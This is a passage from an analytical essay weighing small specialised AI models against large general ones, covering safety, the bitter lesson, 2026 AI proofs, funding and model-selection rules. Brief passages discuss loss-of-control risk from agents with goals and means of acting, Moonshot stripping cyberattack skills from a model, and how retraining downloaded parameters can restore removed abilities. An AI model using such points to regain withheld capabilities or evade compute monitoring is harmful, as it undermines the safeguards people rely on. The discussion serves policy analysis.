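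In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people in it, and never of a model alone. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying is safe because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. A face-recognition system that never makes a mistake can still do great harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority.

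Dobbe nevertheless calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He follows the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who warned of a "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge engineer can build, but programmers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the software should do. Dobbe therefore thinks simpler models make more sense for many safety-critical uses. His warning also applies to a tangle of specialised services, so it supports keeping the whole system simple more than making each part narrow.

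### When the task itself is dangerous

A model that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps chemists avoid them, but it could also help someone who wants to find them. Aguirre accepts that building a model for one task does not prevent this kind of misuse. He would put an expert virology model under stricter regulation even if it only answered questions about viruses.

A program that finds security flaws in software could satisfy Gebru and Torres's demand for a definite purpose, since engineers can measure how many flaws it finds. But the better it is at finding them, the more useful it is to criminals. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI for creating malicious software and on automated tools for finding flaws, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). Companies use similar tools to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and testing a program can't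 show who will use it. Khlaaf similarly argues that a system can meet its specification perfectly and still do harm.

Once a model's parameters are published, its developer cannot recall the copies if someone later discovers a dangerous flaw, whether the model is small or large. Liquid AI's LFM3, a small model of about one gigabyte, takes 80 seconds to download at 100 megabits per second. Kimi K3, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is 1.4 terabytes and takes 31 hours at the same speed, but the news site Forkast points out that people can still copy it and run it where nobody can monitor it. Kimi K3 also needs far more expensive hardware, which limits how many people can use a copy. A provider that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone at once, but this also gives the provider a great deal of control.

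### Removing an ability from a general model

Developers can also try to build a general model without one dangerous ability. Moonshot tried this with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the parameters. InternetUA reports that the company removed cybersecurity material from the training data and from the environments where the model learned by trial and error. It wanted the model to be worse at finding and exploiting security flaws but still good at programming.

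In Moonshot's test of those skills, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these precautions. The previous model had scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. So the precautions removed

(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17%

of the improvement since the previous model. They roughly doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of the test to 19%, but an attacker can often try again or choose an easier target. Moonshot's stated aim was modest. It wanted to avoid publishing a model that would extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, which is a long way from making a model that cannot attack.

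One likely reason for the small effect is that finding a security flaw depends on skills that programmers use all the time, such as reading code and working out how it will handle unexpected input. A developer can't remove those skills without making the model less useful for ordinary work. The effect may also be small because Moonshot started with a model that had already learned a good deal. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model is built on the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, excluding the material from all of the model's training might have had a larger effect.

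Leaving material out of the training data may work better for abilities that depend on specialised facts, because a model cannot easily work those out from general skills. For safety reasons, the developers of Evo 2, a specialised genome model, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. But anyone with a model's parameters can train it further, and may be able to restore what its developer left out.

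Kimi's result is only one case, but it suggests that narrowing a general model protects much less than building a narrow one. Nobody can make CURB-65 attack a computer, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro is only less likely to succeed at it. A hospital that wants a general model to do only one job should therefore limit what the model can reach and what the surrounding software will accept from it, rather than rely on the developer to have removed every other ability.

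### Size, breadth or freedom to act?

Of the three, size is the least likely to be what makes a model dangerous. Larger language models tend to be more capable, but Evo 2 is a large model that only analyses and generates DNA, and a small program with permission to transfer money can empty a bank account.

Breadth matters more, because engineers have to test a broad model in more situations and people can misuse it for more purposes. But even a single task, such as driving, can be very hard to test, and a single ability can be enough for a catastrophe, as the virology model shows. The risk of misuse depends mostly on which abilities a model has and who can use it, since a malicious person can take the harmful actions themselves.

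A model's freedom to act matters most for the risk of accidents and loss of control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and means of acting, and proposes an AI with no goals and few means of acting. Such an AI could still have very broad knowledge. Freedom to act also matters for less dramatic accidents. For example, a wrong medical answer usually harms a patient only when someone or something acts on it.

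Suppose a specialised model wrongly classifies 5 of every 1,000 patients as safe to go home and discharges them automatically. A general model makes 10 such mistakes, but a doctor has to approve each discharge. The general model is then safer only if doctors catch more than half of its mistakes, and the apartment experiments showed how easily people accept a model's errors. If doctors catch only 30%, 7 patients go home wrongly, compared with 5 under the specialised model. The hospital would do better to require approval for the specialised model too.

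## Should research look for other routes if larger models would get there anyway?

For a funding body, the claim that larger models would do the job is a forecast, and events in 2026 made it more plausible, especially in mathematics. Funders still have good reasons to pay for other routes, because some people need results sooner, the forecast may be wrong, and a few companies control the largest models. But these reasons support a variety of research, of which small models are only one part.

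### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin".

Sutton attributes this to computation getting exponentially cheaper. The amount available hardly changes during a single project, so a researcher who wants better results adds what people already know about the subject to the program. A few years later, far more computation is available, and simpler methods that can use it overtake that program.

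In chess, most researchers tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, helped by programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks outperformed hand-designed features. Each time, according to Sutton, built-in knowledge helped at first and pleased the researcher, but progress then stalled, and the breakthrough came from search and learning on a larger scale.

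Sutton's lesson is about general *methods*, though people often read it as being about general *models*. The program that beat Kasparov could only play chess. UCell, the small model that outlines cells, learned from examples by the same general method as a large language model. Even CORELS found its three rules about rearrest by computer search. Someone could therefore accept everything Sutton says about methods and still build specialised models, some of them short enough to read.

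"The Bitter Lesson" is harder to reconcile with a general hope for understandable models. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and wants researchers to stop looking for simple ways to describe them. If recognising a face is that complex, no model that does it well will be easy to understand. Predicting rearrest from a noisy table is a different kind of task, since three rules predicted it about as well as COMPAS did.

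Sutton's essay generalises its lesson from the history of four fields. He did not count the cases in which built-in knowledge lasted, and because the lesson is about the long run, its defenders can dismiss any present exception as temporary. When the economist Brad DeLong reposted the essay in 2025, he asked what range of problems the lesson holds for, which the essay doesn't settle.

Varoquaux and colleagues also dispute that cheaper computation explains the growth of large models. They found that the number of parameters in these models was doubling every five months, a 28-fold increase in two years, while the number of transistors on a chip roughly doubles in that time. Developers must therefore have been spending more. If progress came only from falling prices, a funder could wait for it at almost no cost, but someone has to pay for progress that comes from larger budgets.

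### What would follow if the lesson is true?

A method that wins in the long run can still be the wrong one to fund today. Sutton says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, which is when current patients need treatment. Suppose a specialised program for planning epilepsy surgery could be ready in three years and would spare 200 patients a year a failed operation. If a general model could do the same in eight years, the program would spare 1,000 patients before it became obsolete. If the general model arrived in four years, the program would spare only 200. The moral case for a stopgap therefore depends heavily on how soon the general model arrives, and it weakens as progress speeds up.

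It also matters who else is paying. OpenAI and its partners announced plans in early 2025 to invest more than $100 billion in computing infrastructure. A public grant of $10 million would add at most 0.01% to that, but it could pay for several years of work on a problem that no company cares about. A government could believe that scaling is the most promising route and still put its money elsewhere, because scaling is already well funded.

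The argument is even stronger for an individual researcher. Few university laboratories can train a frontier model, so most of their staff do not have the option of building one instead of working on something else.

### The case against the norm

Varoquaux and colleagues accept that scale is sometimes useful, but they object to the assumption that bigger is always better, which they think perpetuates itself. Researchers earn recognition by setting records on standard tests, and scaling up is the preferred way to set them. Reviewers then ask for larger experiments. One wrote, "I wonder if the problem of this paper would vanish" with more data and a larger model, and asked for a demonstration. The request is reasonable, but a university may be unable to afford the experiment. Academics therefore turn to companies for computing power, which gives them a reason not to criticise those companies.

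The evidence for this is suggestive. Varoquaux and colleagues cite research that found academic teams working without companies had become rarer in fields that need a lot of computation. But AI research was also growing quickly. In the United States, the share of new computer science PhDs specialising in it rose from 10.2% in 2010 to 19.1% in 2021. These academic teams may therefore have done more work in total even as their share fell. Varoquaux and colleagues also do not measure how much research the norm has displaced.

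Some researchers name several subjects that deserve more attention, including how to tell when a prediction is unreliable, how to separate causes from correlations, and what to do when new cases differ from the training data. In a study of epilepsy surgery, logistic regression, decision trees and deep learning all predicted patients' seizures about equally well, so better data might help those patients more than a larger model would. A robot that does household jobs such as serving food used a vision network with only 11 million parameters, and it worked because it trained alongside a human. As earlier sections described, performance on several kinds of task also levels off as models grow.

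Their proposals are modest. Authors should compare large systems with simpler baselines and report the computation, energy and memory they used. Reviewers should not demand experiments more expensive than those already in a paper. The field should give credit for matching existing performance with fewer resources, as well as for improving on it. Scaling enthusiasts could accept all of this, since a comparison with a small baseline is the only way to show that size was necessary.

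### Against a single goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) criticize the field's goal rather than its method. They think researchers disagree so much about what artificial general intelligence (AGI) is that it cannot guide them, and that incentives set the field's direction instead. They cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could earn at least $100 billion in profits, a threshold that does not measure whether anyone can predict seizures.

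One of their worries is the "goal lottery", in which a field adopts a goal through luck or incentives instead of merit. Their historical example is deep learning. Most researchers neglected it for decades, while industry invested in expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because suitable chips had become widely available.

Sutton tells largely the same history but concludes that researchers should have trusted computation sooner, whereas Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that a field should not commit entirely to its favourite approach. Both conclusions fit the past, because the neglected approach was the one that used computation well, but they conflict now that scaling is the favourite. A funder can't learn from this history which neglected approach to support, and for each one that eventually succeeded, there may be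 dozens that deserved their neglect.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals and distributing computing power more evenly among them. Their argument is weaker against large models, because a developer could build a very large model for a specific and worthwhile purpose. They also admit that a shared goal is sometimes necessary, as in the response to climate change.

### What general models did in 2026

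In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes that proof and another OpenAI result in computer science. The science writer Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to do a very demanding physics calculation from his former field, and Claude did it about a month later (*Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, 2026).

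Claude, one of these systems, is a general model that people also use to write letters. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, guesses that the Navier–Stokes model was either GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI sells for general use, or an internal model with the same initial training. The startup Physical Superintelligence, which proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers in November, used its own research system, built around an unreleased Anthropic model, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026).

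General models supplied the mathematical ideas, but the Navier–Stokes, Unique Games and Aaronson–Ambainis proofs all have versions that a proof checker can verify. A proof checker is a narrow program that mathematicians trust because they know the fixed logical rules it applies. This division of labour resembles Vera Zúñiga's hospital system, in which an opaque model reads the notes and ordinary code decides what to accept.

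These results count against the expectation that general models would stall. Varoquaux and colleagues had called general intelligence an "illusory, and unattainable goal" and cited evidence that models exploited shortcuts in tests of reasoning, but such shortcuts cannot explain a correct proof of an open conjecture. Still, success in mathematics tells us little about medicine, where nobody can check within seconds whether a prediction about a patient's seizures is right, and where models may need records that no hospital has collected.

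The origin of the ideas is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the large model succeeded partly because people had been exploring a route of their own.

### What does "ever-larger" mean now?

Sutton expects progress to come from growing computation, while Varoquaux and colleagues think much of it has come from other sources, such as better model designs and training methods. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their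 time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, another LessWrong user points out that the very largest Claude models may have used more. And models below the limit need not be small. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model trained on 22 trillion tokens could therefore have

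10^26 / (6 × 2.2 × 10^13) ≈ 760 billion

parameters in use for every token, and still not exceed 10^26 in its initial training. That is about 450 times as many as Liquid AI's small model LFM3 has.

Kaplan's figures do mean that size has become a poor guide to ability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a law covering only models trained with more than 10^26 operations may miss some highly capable ones. Anthropic has therefore proposed lowering the limit to 10^25. Varoquaux and colleagues had already complained that regulators treat larger models as more powerful and more dangerous.

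Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

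*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these data for METR, which evaluates AI models. It finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the data as evidence that pretraining is still producing gains.

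More computation and better algorithms both lower the loss, so the curve can't show which one caused the drop. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then applied the research accumulated in that time and much larger training runs at about the same time. The published numbers fit that explanation. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the loss fell by 0.08, about as much as the fitted trend gives for the whole period from 2022 to early 2026, so there can have been little improvement in between. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve is partly a delayed catch-up, and a funder shouldn't assume that pace will continue.

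Other measures of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, and a model may improve more at predicting that code than at the tasks a hospital cares about.

The Navier–Stokes result involved another kind of scale, the total time agents spent working. Ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, which adds up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work by one agent. A developer can increase that total without adding parameters to the model. This kind of scaling fits Sutton's lesson very well, since he named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with computation, but it fits the slogan "larger models" less well.

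### Do better algorithms favour small models?

If a new algorithm halves the computation that training needs, a developer can make the same model for half the price or a stronger one for the same price. A laboratory with a small budget benefits from the lower price, while a frontier company usually wants the stronger model. More efficient training therefore makes small models more capable, but it may not let them catch up with larger ones.

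Some improvements also favour large models from the start. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses algorithms that help little or even do harm in small training runs and help more as runs grow. In its example, with invented numbers, a design that uses only part of a model for each token makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Even if a university training at the smaller scale discovered the design, it would gain only 10% in efficiency, while a large company training at the larger scale would gain 300%.

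Better data may be a more equal benefit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models on every combination of publicly known training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They then tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, and improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Since the two were mostly independent, together they amount to a factor of about

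12 × 3.7 ≈ 44

Patel and Han think careful data selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for bad data, while a large model can train on almost everything and still separate out what is useful. They also warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant, because it mainly made very large training runs possible. Their own runs used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the proportions at the frontier could be quite different. Still, the experiment suggests that collecting and cleaning data is a good investment for a funder interested in small models.

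### When the other route ends up using a large model

Neuro-symbolic learning is one of the older alternatives to pure scale. A neural network turns the input into symbols, such as the digits in a photograph of a sum, and a human-readable program computes the answer from them. Traditionally, researchers trained a small network for each task. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a general model given only instructions could replace that network.

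On five standard tests, the best of the trained networks beat the best general model on three, by 11 to 31 percentage points, and lost on the other two, by 15 and 39 points. On the four tests for which Stein and colleagues show results by model size, the gap narrowed as the general models grew. Those models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now well out of date, so current ones would probably do better.

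Some of the trained networks' correct answers were also lucky. In one test, the systems had to work out how people in a story were related. In every case where the trained system was right and the general one was wrong, the trained network had misread the story and reached the correct answer by chance. For instance, it had decided that Benjamin was Timothy's son, which the story did not say. A person reading the program's steps would have found them clear and believed something false. The trained networks were also more fragile. Visual noise that people would hardly notice lowered their scores by 11 and 21 points on two tests, compared with 6 points for the general models.

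Stein and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep the readable program and use a general model to read the input. This partly supports the bitter lesson, because larger models overtook the specially trained part. The program is still useful because it lets people see how the answer follows from the symbols. Research on another route can therefore be worthwhile even if a large model later replaces half of the system it produces.

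### Who holds the power?

Varoquaux and colleagues worry that scale puts AI in the hands of very few companies. In 2023, three large cloud companies provided two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI startups raised. Those startups spent as much as 80 or 90% of their early funding on cloud computing. Suppliers can also compete with their own customers. The startup Jasper licensed a GPT model from OpenAI to sell help with writing, and OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which offered much the same.

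The companies that own the largest models make decisions that affect everyone else. In 2024 OpenAI relaxed its ban on military uses of its products, and it later formed a partnership with the defence company Anduril. Whether or not these decisions were right, the public had no vote on them. This objection would remain even if OpenAI's models were cheap and did the job better than small ones.

Large general models concentrate control over AI, but they also spread its use very widely, and a fair assessment has to count both effects. A village doctor can ask a general model a question in ordinary language. To build a specialised model, the doctor would need thousands of records and someone who knows how to train it. If governments diverted research from general models to specialised ones, the first to benefit might be large hospitals with good data.

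Downloadable models are a middle option, because a company still has to train them but others can then run and adapt them without its permission. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American businesses that use Chinese models of this kind. The Record's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) says the report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough.

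The chairmen call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to ban the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want American developers to build more open models. Their report is political, but it identifies a real limit to the freedom that downloading gives. A company can keep the copy it has, but it depends on the developer for the next version, and the developer can stop publishing at any time.

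A hospital gains more independence when it trains a small model on its own records, but many small models don't offer this because developers adapt them from a large company's model or train them on that model's outputs. A government that mainly wants to spread power could instead pay for shared computing. The United States has begun to do this with a national research facility, though Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard equality with industry as a distant hope.

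Better algorithms could also spread power by bringing capable models within reach of smaller organisations. But backslashN points out that they would also make dangerous models harder to control. Some proposals for international agreements on AI assume that governments can monitor every computing centre large enough to train a dangerous model. The less computation such a model needs, the more centres they would have to monitor.

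### Several routes as insurance

Even a funder who expects scaling to succeed may want insurance against its failure. Suppose a general model will solve a problem with probability *p*. If it doesn't, another line of research would solve it with probability *q*, and a solution is worth *V*. As insurance, that line of research is worth

(1 − *p*) × *q* × *V*

If *p* is 90%, *q* is 20% and *V* is $2 billion, this comes to $40 million. A funder who is 99% sure that scaling will work should pay only a tenth as much. So the 2026 results in mathematics should reduce what funders will pay for insurance in similar subjects, but they should have much less effect where the obstacle is scarce data.

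Each additional route adds less to the chance that something works. If three routes each have an independent 20% chance of working, the first adds 20 percentage points, the second 16 and the third about 13. In practice the routes are seldom independent. A small language model trained on the outputs of a large one will probably share its mistakes, so it offers little protection if the large one has a hidden flaw. A method that doesn't use a language model at all offers better protection, even if it looks less promising.

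Scaling might stop because text runs out, a possibility Patel and Han mention. If better data has driven so much of the progress, progress could slow once developers have used the whole internet, unless text written by models can make up for the shortage. Patel and Han have no particular reason to think it can't. A large model might also become too expensive, its owner might withdraw it, or a government might ban it after an accident.

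Funding other routes as insurance takes researchers' time as well as money. Sutton calls the years that researchers spent building in their own knowledge "a colossal waste", and some of those researchers could have sped up the development of the methods that worked. A funder who spreads grants evenly over every route, good or bad, delays what the best one would achieve.

Another, newer objection is that people could wait. McCandlish says AI already does a growing share of the research on algorithms. If large models become good researchers, they could explore the neglected routes later, faster and more cheaply than people can now. This is a serious reason to postpone some work, such as refining a clever training method for small networks, but not to postpone collecting data. A future AI cannot record the last speakers of a language after they have died, or go back and measure what a hospital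 failed to write down in 2026. Of the alternatives to scale, gathering good data on neglected problems seems the safest to fund, because the data will be useful whichever kind of model people end up using.

### Understanding for its own sake

Some research aims at understanding, and a model that merely succeeds may not be enough for that, depending on what people want to understand. Opaque models can produce results that people understand. Nobody can follow the workings of the system that produced the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, but human experts have read the proof and understood it. Mathematicians who want to know why a theorem is true can therefore learn that from a large model.

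Building a larger model would not answer the questions of researchers who study learning itself. Sutton wants AI "that can discover like we can", and fears that building in human discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works. The question behind BabyLM, for example, is how a system could learn from as little language as a child hears. Training a model on trillions of words can't answer that, however well the model speaks, because the small amount of data is part of the question.

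Whether taxpayers should fund such work is the same question as whether they should fund astronomy. Most countries fund some astronomy, and few people demand medical benefits from it. Small models are cheap to study, so a government that values this knowledge can support a good deal of research for less than the price of a single frontier training run, without having to predict which models hospitals will use in ten years.

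## What rule should someone choosing a model follow?

For most choices, a good rule is to set minimum standards for performance and explanation, discard the models that fail them, and then weigh cost, speed and other differences among the rest. Simpler rules often lead to the same choice in easy cases, but in harder ones they may fail to settle the choice or ignore something that matters.

### Four rules

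The most modest rule is to prefer the simpler model only in a tie. London's objection doesn't apply to this rule, because nobody gives up any accuracy, but people have to decide what counts as a tie. *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (2026) compares models that sort incoming requests, and where it finds no significant difference, it favours the option that depends least on outside suppliers. Each option faced the same 60 distinct cases. If one option got 9 cases right that the other got wrong, and 3 wrong that the other got right, it would be ahead by ten percentage points, but the difference would not be significant on a standard test (p ≈ 0.15). A hospital using this rule should decide in advance how large a gap to ignore, and test the models on enough patients to detect a larger one.

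Rudin's proposed ban on opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions also applies only when an understandable model performs as well, but it would shift the job of looking for that alternative to the organisations that make and sell opaque models. Rudin suggests that selling an opaque model when an equally accurate understandable one exists could count as false advertising. A company that profits from an opaque model has little reason to search for its replacement, so Rudin suggests paying the developer of an understandable model a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She accepts that a law applied too broadly could drive companies out of fields where machine learning would help.

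A company can't prove that no understandable model exists, so a regulator would have to say how much searching is enough, for instance by naming standard methods that every company must try. Companies may object that outside checks would expose trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg answer that disclosure need not be all or nothing, so a company could show some details to a regulator without publishing them.

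A third approach is to set a required level of accuracy and choose the cheapest model that reaches it. Simon's satisficing would accept any model that reaches it. This rule favours small models because it gives no credit for accuracy beyond the required level. That level should be based on what the task requires rather than on the best model's score. Da Silva Barros and colleagues mostly accepted models within 5% of the best score. If the best score rises from 90 to 99, that standard rises from about 85 to about 94, although users may need no more accuracy than before.

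It is also easy to leave the required level out by accident. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues for "task-relevant sufficiency" and proposes choosing the model with the highest value of

performance / (energy + λ × cost)

where λ sets how much money counts beside energy. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and the bottom line comes to 10. It scores 0.095. A model that is right half the time, with a bottom line of 1, scores 0.5 and wins, even if the task is a yes-or-no question and a coin would do as well. The paper's text asks for expert-level performance, but anyone using the formula has to add that condition separately.

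The last rule is to give each consideration a weight, score each model and choose the one with the highest total. It is the most flexible of the four, and can take account of a small gain in accuracy or a large saving in time. But a large enough saving can outweigh any number of wrong decisions, and people can adjust the weights until they get the answer they wanted.

### Screen first, then weigh

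Siraj and Barbati combine a required level with weighing, and try to use weights only where they are needed. Their procedure has a screening stage and a preference stage, which work as follows:

1. Remove any model that breaks a hard constraint, such as a data-protection rule.
2. Remove any model that is no better than some other model on reliability, energy, money or time per step, and worse on at least one of them.
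3. For the task in question, calculate the energy, money and time that each remaining model uses per completed task. Remove models that are too unlikely to complete it, and again remove any that another model beats in this way.
4. If more than one model is left, ask how much the user cares about energy, money and time, and rank the models by those weights.

They illustrate this with six invented models:

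| Model | Reliability per step | Energy per step (Wh) | Cost per step (cents) | Time per step (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.5% | 0.400 | 3.00 | 2.7 |
| B | 99.0% | 0.220 | 1.20 | 2.1 |
| C | 97.0% | 0.060 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| D | 96.0% | 0.075 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| E | 98.5% | 0.320 | 1.80 | 3.6 |
| F | 93.0% | 0.030 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

D is worse than C on every count, and E is worse than B, so neither is worth choosing for a task of any length. For a task of 3 steps that the agent can repeat freely, F beats all the others, however the measures are weighted. For a task of 40 steps, the choice is between B and C. C uses 8.1 watt-hours and costs 34 cents per completed task but takes 203 seconds, while B uses 13.2 watt-hours, costs 72 cents and takes 126 seconds. Someone in a hurry would choose B, and most others would choose C. If the same task includes a payment, so that the agent gets only two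 attempts and must have a 95% chance of success, A is the only model reliable enough, though it uses more than twice as much energy as C.

The procedure also shows how much the weights matter. For a 60-step task, A, B and C all pass the screening. Siraj and Barbati tried every combination of weights in steps of 0.01, and B came first for 66% of them, C for 33% and A for less than 1%. A company in this position only has to agree on whether it cares much more about energy and money than about time, not on exact weights.

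One weakness is that the scores depend on which models are compared. On each criterion, the best remaining model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. At 60 steps, B takes 5% longer than A and still scores 0.97 on time, because C takes more than twice as long as either. If C were withdrawn, B would become the slowest and its time score would fall to 0, even though its speed had not changed.

The procedure also leaves out understandability. Someone who values it can add it as a criterion, but the screening will then remove fewer models. Even a very inaccurate model will pass if it is easier to understand than all its rivals, because no rival is better on every criterion. Removing it would require a minimum standard of accuracy. The screening doesn't require weighting the criteria, but choosing which ones to include still depends on what the person values.

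### Three cases

The table below covers three cases. A lender compares a short scorecard, which adds up points for each applicant, with an opaque model. Simple models do well at tasks like credit scoring, and on FICO's data understandable and opaque models performed equally well. A company that wants an agent to do a 100-step office task compares Siraj and Barbati's models. A mathematician wants a proof of a conjecture that no model has yet proved.

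| Rule | Credit scoring | 100-step office task | Open research problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler model in a tie | Scorecard if the two perform equally, otherwise the more accurate model | A, because the models are not tied | No answer, because nobody knows whether the models are tied |
| Rudin's proposal | Scorecard if it is as accurate, otherwise either | No answer, because every candidate is opaque | Does not apply, because people can check the proof |
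| Required level, then lowest cost | Scorecard if it reaches the level, even if the opaque model is better | B if the agent can retry freely; A if it must have a 90% chance of success within three attempts | No answer until some model succeeds |
| Weigh everything | Opaque model if its extra accuracy is worth more than what the lender and applicants lose | B, unless speed gets more than half the weight | Large model if the extra chance of a proof is worth the extra cost |

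The rules lead the lender to the same choice when the models perform equally, but can lead to different choices when they don't. Suppose the lender makes 100,000 loans a year, and the opaque model would save $1 million a year by preventing 200 more defaults than the scorecard, at $5,000 each. Under the tie rule, the lender would choose the opaque model, and Rudin's proposal would allow that choice. A lender that only requires a certain level of accuracy would ignore the savings, while one that weighs everything would have to decide whether giving applicants clear reasons is worth $1 million a year.

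The rules lead to different choices on the office task because B is cheaper but less reliable. At 100 steps, B uses 60 watt-hours and costs $3.28 per completed task, while A uses 66 watt-hours and costs $4.95. But B completes only 37% of its attempts, and A completes 61%. For a 90% chance of success within three attempts, each attempt must have at least a 54% chance of succeeding, so B falls short. With only one attempt, even A would be far below 90%.

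For the mathematician, most of the rules require information that nobody has. Weighing at least gives a method. Suppose a large model has a 5% chance of finding the proof and costs $200,000 to run, while a small one has a 1% chance and costs $20,000. If the proof is worth $10 million, the large model is the better bet, with an expected gain of $300,000 against $80,000. If the proof is worth $2 million, the large model loses $100,000 on average and the small one breaks even. These chances are guesses, though. Since a proof checker can verify any proof a model finds, the mathematician may do better to run the small model first and pay for the large one only if the small one fails.

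### Spare capacity

Siraj and Barbati distinguish tasks where quality beyond the required level has no value, such as writing a summary that must contain certain facts, from tasks where extra quality is valuable, such as drafting a report. A company can choose a model twice, once counting the extra quality and once ignoring it, then compare the two choices to see how much more energy, money and time it uses to get that quality.

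Extra ability may also be useless today and valuable later because goals change. A hospital that only wants pneumonia scores this year may want summaries of patients' notes next year, and a general model could provide both. Suppose the larger model costs *c* more each year, the new goal would arrive after *t* years with probability *p*, and having the larger model already would save the hospital *S* in switching costs. Paying for spare capacity is then worthwhile if

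*c* × *t* < *p* × *S*

If the larger model costs $20,000 more a year, and a change in three years would force a $150,000 switch from the smaller model, the chance of that change must be above 40% to justify choosing the larger model.

Spare capacity is most valuable when replacing a model is slow or expensive, for example because the model is built into a scanner, the replacement needs a regulator's approval, or patients would have to wait. It is worth little to a customer who rents a model online and can switch within a day, perhaps to a better model released since the first choice. Siraj and Barbati recommend keeping dated measurements of every candidate and repeating the calculation when prices or models change, which makes switching even easier. A larger model does not avoid all the work of switching, because the hospital would still have to test it on the new task. Small models can also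 be adaptable, since doctors can change one line of a short rule when treatment improves.

If nobody has to name the future goal, people can use "we might need it" to justify a model of any size, because someone can always imagine a task that needs a larger one. Anyone who makes this argument should say what the goal is, how likely it is and when it would arise, and give a reason to think the larger model would meet it and the smaller one would not.

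### Rules that institutions already apply

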